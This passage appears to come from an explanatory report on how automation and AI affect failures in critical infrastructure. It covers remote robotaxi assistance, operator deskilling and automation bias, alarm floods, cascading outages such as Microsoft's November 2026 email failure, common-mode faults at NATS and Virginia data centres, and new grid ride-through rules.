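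The alternative is to reduce the number of requests. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when the staff are overloaded. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and ask less often. That means fewer human checks, but the lost checks are probably not very valuable, since Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

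A company can also sort the queue by urgency. Waymo told the city hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems. Triage would let staff deal first with a car stopped in front of an ambulance, though it would not reduce the number of stopped cars in the model.

Waymo's blackout fixes are sensible but only address blackouts. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for fireworks, and several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes. Traffic kept tow trucks from reaching the disabled cars, and some removals took three to four hours (CBS News, *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*). In November, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before a forecast storm and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Taking the cars off the streets in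 advance avoids the queue for help, but it isn't possible before an earthquake, which is one reason the city wants regulators to require emergency plans.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Even with enough staff, the backup depends on whether each person can do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a widely cited paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest usually includes taking over when the automation fails, which may be the hardest task.

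Her first concern was that people get worse at controlling a process by hand if they rarely do it, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Yet the operator usually has to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, as the waterworks controller did when its chlorine sensor drifted. By the time the operator can see the fault, the controller may have little room left to correct it.

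The last irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. This makes the problem hard to solve by improving the AI. A controller that fails once in five years may hand over to someone who has never had to run the plant without it, whereas weekly failures would have given that person regular practice.

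### Evidence of lost skill and misplaced trust

Aviation provides some of the most relevant evidence on skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks they normally leave to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. By analogy, a waterworks operator might remember how to start a pump by hand but struggle to work out which pump to start.

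*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The study included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

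*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how well professionals catch an AI's mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 breast scans, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
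|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got fewer than half the scans right. Expertise therefore gives some protection against wrong suggestions, which makes the loss of skill more worrying. If automation also removes the routine work that turns beginners into experts, a utility could eventually have few people able to overrule its automated systems.

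Reading scans differs from running a power grid, and the error rate in the experiment was far higher than any operator would accept from a control system. But rarer errors could be even harder to catch, because people have less reason to look for them.

A machine can also fail by following bad human advice. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo designs its cars to reject unsafe suggestions, but this car had requested help to resolve its uncertainty, and neither the assistant nor the car caught the error.

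### False alarms and alarm floods

Like an alarm, a robotaxi's request for confirmation takes a person's attention and usually turns out to be unnecessary. An unnecessary request takes a few seconds to handle on a normal day, but during the blackout it could delay the answer to a car that was really stuck.

In the earlier example of a utility with 200 sensors, the detector raised about 730 false alarms a year and 100 real ones. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, staff spend about 180 hours a year on false alarms. They can manage that workload, but a technician who has found nothing wrong seven times out of eight will be tempted to check the next alarm less carefully, or later.

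Adjusting the detector's sensitivity therefore also affects how seriously staff take its alarms. A change that catches a few more faults but doubles the number of false alarms may look good in a laboratory test, yet it could make the plant less safe if staff begin to ignore the alarms.

During an emergency, real alarms can be as much of a problem as false ones. The American alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator, and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in July 1994. Alarms arrived every 2.4 seconds on average, too fast for the operators to read them properly, let alone decide which mattered.

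One disturbance at the refinery set off a flood of alarms because it upset many parts of the plant, each with its own alarm. None of those alarms came from AI, but AI monitoring could add to such a flood, since a model trained on normal operation may flag nearly every reading in an abnormal plant. It could also help by grouping alarms that share a cause, but operators would then depend on its diagnosis when conditions are least like its training data.

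### How long a takeover takes

Even an attentive, skilled person needs time to take control. The best measurements come from cars whose driver has to take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews these studies and reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with individual studies' averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers tended to react faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been doing another task, especially a mentally demanding one.

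At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds. A system that allows for the average driver would leave many others without enough time to take over. The car has to alert the driver early enough to allow for slow responses, which it can do only if it detects the problem early.

Understanding a large plant also takes longer than taking hold of a steering wheel. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In a spreading blackout, successive waves of outages are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, so an engineer who had not been following the grid closely could still be working out what had happened when the next wave arrived. If a learned controller had been operating the grid, the engineer would also have to find out which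 lines it had switched in the past hour, and perhaps why.

People backing up an automated system are under less pressure if it can wait for them safely. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A robotaxi waiting in the middle of a junction is less safe, and Smith argues that standards for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. A power grid has no equivalent safe stop, so its controller has to keep the system stable until people can respond.

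Practice also helps. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or training them on simulators if that was impractical. During manual periods, the plant gives up whatever the automation saves. Simulators avoid that loss and let staff rehearse dangerous faults, but, as she pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. She argued that operators need training in general strategies, rather than specific responses, to handle unforeseen faults.

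## How one failure spreads to others

The San Francisco blackout spread in two ways. Traffic lights went dark because they depended on the burning substation for power. Drivers and robotaxis then had to work out who should go first, and the robotaxis sent requests to a remote team that fell behind. In most cascades, both things happen: systems lose something they depend on, and the surviving parts have to take over the load of the failed ones.

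### Load that shifts to the survivors

The simplest mathematical description of a cascade is a branching process, which epidemiologists also use for outbreaks. Suppose each failure causes r further failures on average. The first failure causes r more, those cause r × r, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

That gives 2 failures at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. At r = 1 the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until no parts are left to fail.

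Most cascades are much smaller than the average. Suppose the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean r = 0.9. More than half of all cascades then end after one or two failures, but nearly 2 percent reach 100 or more. An operator could see dozens of harmless incidents before a disastrous one, even if the system had not changed.

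The value of r depends on how heavily the system is loaded. In a hypothetical grid, 101 lines carry 60 MW each, and their spare capacity ranges evenly from 0 to 120 MW. If one line trips, its 60 MW divides equally among the other 100, so each gets an extra 0.6 MW. Lines with less than 0.6 MW to spare will overload. On average, that is 0.5 percent of the 100 lines, or half a line, so r = 0.5.

In a similar grid where each line carries 80 MW and has between 0 and 100 MW to spare, the same calculation gives an r of 0.8, and the expected total rises from 2 failures to 5. With 90 MW on each line and 0 to 90 MW to spare, r reaches 1. A 50% increase in the power carried has taken this grid from small, self-limiting cascades to cascades whose expected size has no limit.

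The branching model describes actual outages fairly well, even though power in a real grid does not divide equally between lines. Dobson (2012), in *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages from Utility Data with a Branching Process*, fitted the model to about a decade of line outages recorded by an American utility, and it reproduced the pattern of cascade sizes. In such records, r tends to rise in later waves, so a cascade that has already gone through several waves is harder to stop than a new one.

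### Networks that depend on each other

The best-known model of failures that cross from one system to another comes from Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. They had in mind the Italian blackout of September 2003 and the way power stations and communications can depend on each other.

The model has two networks with the same number of nodes. Each node in the first depends on one partner in the second, and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and the node is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. Removing some nodes from the first network disables their partners in the second. Losing those partners cuts off other nodes in the second network from its main cluster, which disables the partners of those nodes in the first. Failures continue back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail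 or almost none still work.

For randomly wired networks, a short equation gives the result. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and S the share still working at the end. In a single network,

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of a node's links leads to the main cluster. With two interdependent networks, a node and its partner must both pass this test, so the equation becomes

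S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

With four links per node, a single network shrinks gradually as it loses nodes and falls apart only when 75 percent are gone. An interdependent pair of such networks falls apart after losing 39 percent. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31 percent to almost zero, so the earlier decline would give an operator little warning.

Later work cast doubt on how well this describes real grids. A tripped line can overload distant lines as well as neighbouring ones. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared measures based only on a grid's wiring diagram with a model of its power flows, and found that measures based on the wiring alone can be misleading. A power station may also keep running after it loses its communications link.

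*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017) most directly challenges the abrupt collapse predicted by Buldyrev and colleagues. In it, Korkali and colleagues simulated a power grid with a communications network that helps operators control it. Closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme version, because the ability to respond during a cascade outweighed the extra ways to fail. Buldyrev and colleagues' equations do produce an abrupt collapse, but this follows from the assumption that a component always fails when it loses its partner. The important question for an operator is how long, if at all, equipment can keep running without the service it depends on.

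### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 and 13 November 2026, a cascade of failures disabled email and other Microsoft 365 services around the world for almost 24 hours. It began in Microsoft's gateway servers, which receive connections from programs such as Outlook and pass them on.

In July, Microsoft had installed a fix on these servers that contained a hidden defect. It involved a lock, a mechanism that lets only one process at a time use a shared resource. Under heavy load, the queue for the lock could use up a server's processing power and memory until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had usually run its load tests on weaker ones, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

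Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that exposed the defect: reduced capacity, extra traffic from Teams, and the daily peak in North America. Nearly 14 percent of capacity was already out of service when the extra traffic arrived. Microsoft describes this as planned maintenance, although in its preliminary report it had blamed an unrelated issue from the day before. The extra traffic came at 1:07 UTC on 12 November, when a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, switch automatically to this gateway, which it shared with Exchange Online, the email service. Microsoft says its servers could normally have handled all three conditions together.

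Isolated servers began to fail in some regions after the Teams switch, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. The main outage began about 15 hours later, at 16:20 UTC, as North American traffic peaked. Traffic management software redirected connections from the failed servers to those still working. This is the right response when a few machines break, but here it triggered the same defect in healthy servers.

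In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the North American servers stopped responding. The software then sent traffic to other regions, which spread the disruption globally, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Microsoft had divided its servers into separate groups to contain such a failure, but another fault stopped those divisions from working.

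Engineers took until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, to establish that total traffic had not risen. Each remaining server was busier because so many others were out of service. By then the responders were also struggling to coordinate. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats during the outage, according to company memos described in Mint's *What is 'Code Red' declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*.

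Restarting the servers did not help at first, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back online. Microsoft's usual tools also could not quickly undo a change that was months old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a correction, restart it again and put it back (El Cronista, *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, 2026). Teams and the company's file services recovered sooner because Microsoft could move them to its other gateway.

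Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents caused the outage (Castro 2026, *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*). Microsoft sells AI agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the sequence it describes makes sense without AI, and similar outages had happened before. In October 2025, a bad configuration knocked out some of the machines that deliver web content for Microsoft and its customers, which left traffic unevenly spread across the rest (ITPro, *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*). In January 2026, Microsoft blamed another outage on too much load while maintenance had reduced capacity (CRN, *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage*).

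### Why no single condition was enough

Conditions that are harmless separately can start a collapse together. As a simplified example, suppose 100 servers equally share a normal load of 75 units, and the defect makes a server lock up when its load goes above one unit.

| Situation | Servers working | Total load | Load per server, as a share of its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 75 | 75% |
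| 14 servers out | 86 | 75 | 87% |
| 15 units of extra load | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Both | 86 | 90 | 105% |
| 10 more servers fail | 76 | 90 | 118% |
| 20 servers left | 20 | 90 | 450% |

An engineer who checked the maintenance and the extra load separately would have approved both, with at least 10 percent to spare each time, but together they overload every server. The first failures then increase the overload on the remaining servers, which must share the same 90 units of load.

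The last row helps to explain the slow recovery. If engineers restart ten servers and add them to the 20 still running, each of the 30 faces three times its limit, and the restarted ones fail again. The engineers have to bring back at least 70 at once or hold back most of the traffic. Acting early would have meant turning away much less load. Turning away 5 units at the start would have brought the 86 servers down to 99 percent of their limit, whereas with 20 servers left, the company would have to turn away 70 of the 90 units.

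The 14 percent is the only figure in the example that comes from the real outage. The example counts the defect as part of each server's limit. Without the defect, a server might have handled 1.25 units, and both conditions together would have brought the 86 servers to only 84 percent of their limit. All the servers had the same defect, so the outage was partly a common-mode failure, and adding more identical machines would have raised the threshold without removing the defect.

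### A chlorine alarm sent by email

Microsoft's customers experienced the outage as the loss of something they depended on. Hundreds of British hospitals, GP practices and community health services had problems. Some operations did not go ahead, and some staff went back to paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). A hospital network in Toronto declared a "code grey", its signal for an infrastructure failure. (A fault at the US aviation regulator also grounded flights that day, but the two events were separate.)

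One of the clearest cases of physical harm happened at the swimming pool of the Hotel Ling Bao, part of the Phantasialand theme park in Brühl, Germany. On Friday 13 November, the pool's automatic chlorine dosing system malfunctioned. A safety system detected the fault and emailed warnings, but they never arrived, as Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Outlook-Störung war Grund für 15 Verletzte im Phantasialand* reports. The dosing system put too much chlorine into the water, and guests began to complain of irritated airways. Fifteen people were hurt, and four of them went to hospital, one with moderately serious injuries.

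The dosing fault put chlorine in the pool, and the Outlook outage kept the warning from reaching anyone who could stop it. The headlines blamed Outlook. Rhein-Zeitung's *Outlook-Störung Grund für Verletzte in Phantasialand* (2026) calls the outage a contributing cause. The account comes from the park, which gave it to the broadcaster WDR. The park has some reason to stress Microsoft's part, though the timing fits its account.

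Microsoft says it eventually delivered all the queued business email. That reassures a company waiting for an invoice, but a chlorine warning that arrives hours late is useless to the people in the water.

Unlike the waterworks, where a drifting sensor hid the extra chlorine, the hotel pool had working monitoring. Its weak point was an office email service that the hotel had made part of its safety equipment, perhaps without anyone realising it. A cut-off that stopped the dosing pump at a chlorine limit would not have needed email, and even a loud bell beside the pool would have alerted someone.

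### Normal accidents and the replies

The Microsoft outage fits a pattern that the sociologist Charles Perrow described in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They also have tight coupling, meaning that there is too little slack between the parts.

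Complexity produces unexpected combinations of small failures, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. He was sceptical of adding safety devices, since each one adds new interactions. Microsoft's failover and rerouting were safety measures, but they helped spread the overload.

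Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. Complex systems need people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled ones need fast, centralised responses decided in advance. He thought no organisation could do both well.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed with Perrow. They studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), three of them, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, described how carrier crews train constantly, check one another's work and let even junior sailors halt a landing. Authority follows rank in routine work and moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge when trouble starts. If that is right, organisations can manage the conflict Perrow described.

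In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare high-reliability theory with Perrow's theory. He expected the record to favour the high-reliability view, since there had been no accidental nuclear war. Instead he found many near misses, including some that safety measures had helped to cause, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better.

Critics have found weaknesses in both theories. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling well enough to measure them, and that the theory explains only a small class of accidents. Many disasters that seem like bad luck involved warnings that managers ignored. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Nancy Leveson and colleagues objected that some of the Berkeley group's examples had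 more slack than the systems Perrow's theory describes. Unlike a power grid, which has to keep running, an aircraft carrier can suspend flights when conditions are bad.

The Microsoft outage gives some support to each side. As Perrow would expect, the conditions were each tolerable but combined in an unusual way, and the safety measures spread the damage. But testing on the newer machines might have found the defect, and the isolated server failures gave some hours of warning, a kind of signal that high-reliability organisations try to take seriously. One accident cannot settle whether accidents are inevitable. Perrow's most useful point holds either way, because an operator who cannot foresee every combination of faults can still add slack between the parts.

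### What AI changes

AI could make cascades worse in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The first is speed. Ordinary automation already acts faster than people can respond. In one outage, rerouting helped to disable most of Microsoft's North American gateway servers an hour before engineers understood the problem. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour and leave fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. This is still a forecast for AI in infrastructure. Fast action can also stop a cascade, and the simulated grid controllers described earlier limited some cascades and made others worse.

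AI also lets operators use more of their capacity, but the evidence that this makes cascades larger is indirect. Better solar forecasts let the British grid operator hold less in reserve, and the branching model shows why running closer to the limit makes cascades larger. But there seems to be no well-documented cascade in which AI had reduced the safety margin. The effect also depends on what the margin was for. If forecast errors halve and the operator halves the reserve that covers them, the risk from bad forecasts may stay about the same, but the operator loses spare power that might have helped with an unrelated fault on the same afternoon.

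The most direct evidence is for hidden dependence on cloud services, at least for office tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer connectors that let their AI models work with Microsoft 365. During the Microsoft outage, OpenAI recorded elevated errors in its connector, and many requests to Anthropic's mail, calendar and search tools failed, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. An assistant that relied on those tools could become much less useful even if its model still worked.

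The same could happen closer to physical equipment, since some industrial devices with built-in AI need an internet connection. A waterworks might buy a pump controller from one company that runs the controller's model on a second company's servers, which rely on a third company's login service. The utility's diagrams would probably show only the first company. This scenario is inferred from how vendors build cloud software, not from a documented accident at a water plant.

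Finally, AI can depend on the infrastructure it helps to run. A grid operator might use a cloud-based model to plan how to restore power after a blackout. The data centre probably has backup generators, but the telephone exchanges and mobile masts between it and the control room may have only a few hours of battery power. If those batteries run out, the control room could lose access to the model until power returns, and staff who can no longer plan the restoration by hand would need the model to restore it.

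The full loop is so far only an argument. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) make a related one about environmental harm in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*. They expect this harm to spread through feedbacks as AI becomes part of physical and economic infrastructure, but acknowledge that such risks are hard to quantify. The evidence that data centres can disturb the grid is stronger. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand almost at once as they switched to backup power, according to NERC, the North American grid reliability body. This left grid operators with a sudden surplus of power. The disturbance came from the size of the load and the way its protective equipment responded, not from any AI decision.

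Microsoft may soon provide a small test of the loop, as it plans to use AI agents to help engineers diagnose future outages, Mint reports. The agents could be valuable because engineers took a long time in November to work out that the problem was missing servers rather than increased traffic. But that outage also affected Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so the agents would need to run on systems that do not depend on the gateways they are diagnosing.

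## Faults that strike many places at once

A common-mode failure has a shared cause, such as the same software, supplier, training data or settings at every site. Unlike a cascade, it can happen without a path from one failed part to the next.

Suppose twenty towns use the same pump controller, and each town's controller has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, one town's controller fails about every five years, and the other nineteen towns can lend it water tankers and repair crews. If the failures all come from one shared defect, the average number of failures is the same, but all twenty controllers fail together about once a century, and every town needs tankers in the same week.

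Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared AI models, but they do not measure this. The best-documented correlated failures in infrastructure so far involve conventional software and protective equipment.

### How a shared cause weakens a backup

Suppose the waterworks has a main pump controller and a backup, and loses control of the pump only if both fail. Each has probability p of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is p × p. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, corrects this for shared causes. If a fraction b of each controller's failures come from something that disables both, then

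chance that both fail ≈ ((1 − b)p)² + bp

The first term is the chance that two separate failures coincide, and the second is the chance of a shared failure. The table uses p = 0.001. For three controllers, the first term is cubed instead of squared.

| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Both of two controllers fail | All of three controllers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
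| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If one failure in ten has a cause common to both controllers, losing both is about a hundred times more likely than if their failures were independent. A third identical controller then adds almost no protection. Making each controller ten times more reliable cuts the risk of losing both by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a hundred if failures were independent.

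It is hard to estimate b, the share of failures that affect both units at once, because double failures are rare and a single plant has little data on them. A checklist in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values of roughly 1 to 10 percent for sensors, depending on how well the designers have separated them. Those values are for hardware, which wears out at different times in different units. Two copies of the same program normally do the same thing with the same input, so for software defects b can be close to 100 percent.

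### One flight plan stops two computers

Britain's air traffic control provider, NATS, had a backup of this kind on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority set up an independent review, which published its final report in 2024 and traced that day's disruption to a single valid flight plan.

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris across British airspace. Its route included two waypoints with the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in northern France. To extract the British part of the route, NATS software looked for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace. The filed plan did not list the exit point, so the software searched for the next waypoint after it, which was Deauville. It instead found the first DVL in the plan, the one in North Dakota.

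The aircraft now appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The program could not resolve this and shut itself down to avoid passing false data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and shut down too. Both had stopped within 20 seconds.

Controllers still had radar and radio, and the system had stored about four hours of flight data. After that, staff had to enter plans by hand, and NATS restricted traffic to keep it safe. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

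The backup would have helped if a disk had failed in the main computer, but it could not help with this flight plan because it ran the same code on the same input. The software had processed millions of plans, none with this combination, so its long record of working correctly did not reveal the fault. No AI was involved, but two copies of a trained model would usually have the same weakness.

### The Northern Virginia disconnection of July 2026

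Northern Virginia has the largest collection of data centres in the world. On the morning of 22 July 2026, many of them disconnected from the grid within about a minute and a half, removing some 3,800 megawatts (MW) of demand. PJM, which runs the grid there and serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago, had never seen a larger event of this type.

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account of a fault on a 230-kilovolt line owned by the utility Dominion, together with Dominion's preliminary findings. A conductor overheated and pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because someone had not tightened the bolts properly. The resulting short circuit lowered the voltage nearby. The line's protective equipment worked correctly and cut off the fault in two to three cycles of the alternating current, or at most a twentieth of a second.

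Such equipment then switches the line back on automatically, because many faults, like a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault had not cleared, so each attempt caused another short circuit.

| Time | Event in Dominion's timeline |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 07:56:25 | One end reconnects and disconnects |
| 07:56:30 | The other end reconnects and disconnects |
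| 07:56:33 | Data centres drop 2,970 MW |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end tries once more, then stays disconnected |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drop another 1,099 MW |

A brief voltage dip can crash servers, so data centre owners install protection that monitors the incoming supply and switches the site to batteries and generators if the voltage looks wrong. Some of this protection counts dips. NS Energy, reporting on an earlier investigation by NERC, describes a typical setting in which the site moves to backup power after three disturbances within one minute and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand.

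By 07:56:33 the line had short-circuited four times in 21 seconds, which would have triggered that setting wherever the voltage dips were deep enough. The timing fits this explanation, but PJM has said only that the sites' response to voltage disturbances was probably the cause. Neither company has published the settings of the individual data centres.

Protection logic disconnected the data centres, and no AI system made the decision. Many of them run AI, but the same logic would have disconnected any other servers too.

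Each owner's switch to backup power worked as intended, but the grid suddenly had far more generation than demand. Dominion's area lost 22 percent of its load, and frequency across the wider grid rose from 60 to 60.092 hertz. Voltage also rose. Heavily loaded lines lose some voltage, so utilities connect devices called capacitor banks to raise it. When the load disappeared, the lines lost less voltage, but the capacitors were still raising it.

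According to PJM, the high voltage then drove the second group of data centres off the grid. If so, a common-mode failure had started a small cascade. This is less certain than the rest of the account, because the line's last two attempts came seconds before the second drop and may have contributed. In PJM's load data, almost the entire fall had also happened by 07:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's second wave, and the two waves add up to more than the total. Both companies call their findings preliminary.

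Automatic equipment and operators disconnected capacitors, power stations reduced output, and the balance between supply and demand was back within limits in nine minutes. The customers returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability, but the head of Ting Labs, which runs a network of electrical sensors, told Reuters that nearby customers had flickering lights and odd noises from refrigerators and air conditioners (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*).

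The July 2024 disconnection described earlier and another in February 2025 each involved about 1,500 MW in the same area. After the first, Stradford (2025), an engineering consultant, pointed out that planners usually prepare for the loss of power stations and had not planned for many loads dropping at once through "common-mode control failures". The third event was two and a half times as large, partly because there are more data centres. A setting that was harmless at a few sites now affects as much demand as several power stations supply.

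Wind and solar farms had a similar problem years ago, when their electronics disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM responded in 2019 with voluntary guidelines, but this time it wants binding rules.

### Rules for staying connected

Engineers call the ability to stay on the grid through a short disturbance "ride-through". PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) sets minimum ride-through times for sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above.

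| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | It may disconnect |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | Indefinitely |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

A site may use less power during a deep voltage dip, but must return to at least 90 percent of its earlier consumption within two seconds after the voltage recovers. Each short circuit on 22 July lasted at most a fifth of the shortest time in the table, so under these rules no single dip would have justified disconnecting.

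The draft also bars sites from disconnecting merely because they have counted a certain number of dips. If the equipment needs such a counter, it must allow at least six dips in 90 seconds. The July fault produced six in 81 seconds, counting every attempt in Dominion's timeline, so a counter set to the minimum would only just have allowed them.

PJM (2026) filed its proposal with FERC, the federal energy regulator, on 16 November and asked for it to take effect on 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM believes the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. That seems right for the first wave, provided the sites obeyed them. Including existing sites matters a great deal because PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of these loads. The Texas grid operator's rules, by contrast, exempt many sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November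 2025, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026).

National standards are taking longer. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set by the end of the year. These passed NERC's final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The drafts cover matters such as modelling data, communications and the coordination of protective settings. They don't set minimum ride-through times, but PJM expects those in 2027.

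A common minimum may create a weaker version of the original problem. If most owners set their equipment to disconnect as soon as the rules allow, a low-voltage disturbance lasting 0.3 seconds could make it all disconnect at once. Such disturbances should be much rarer than the ones that cause trouble now, so the rules are still a clear improvement. But owners whose equipment can stay connected longer than the minimum would help the grid by allowing it to do so.

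### Chargers that all start at midnight

Sites can also act together when nothing is broken. If many devices use the same rule to find the cheapest hour, they will all pick the same one.

Suppose 100 electric cars in a neighbourhood each need two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts (kW), and electricity is cheap from midnight to 8 am. If charging were spread evenly over the eight hours, the cars would draw 175 kW. If every car's software starts charging at midnight, they would draw 700 kW until 2 am. That would overload a local transformer built for 400 kW, even though the cars' average draw over the eight hours is less than half its capacity.

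In *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (2011), Ramchurn and colleagues warned that software agents optimising each home separately could behave so similarly that they create new peaks in demand. They then simulated a scheme for Britain's 26 million homes in which agents gradually adapted how they delayed appliances as prices changed. The homes no longer all shifted their electricity use together, and the scheme cut peak household demand by up to 17 percent and carbon emissions by up to 6 percent.

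*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with Canadian drivers. Cheaper night-time electricity moved charging out of the busy hours but created new, larger peaks when many cars started at once. Central scheduling removed that problem, and drivers tolerated it well. But it also puts every car under one program, so a bad update could stop or start them all.

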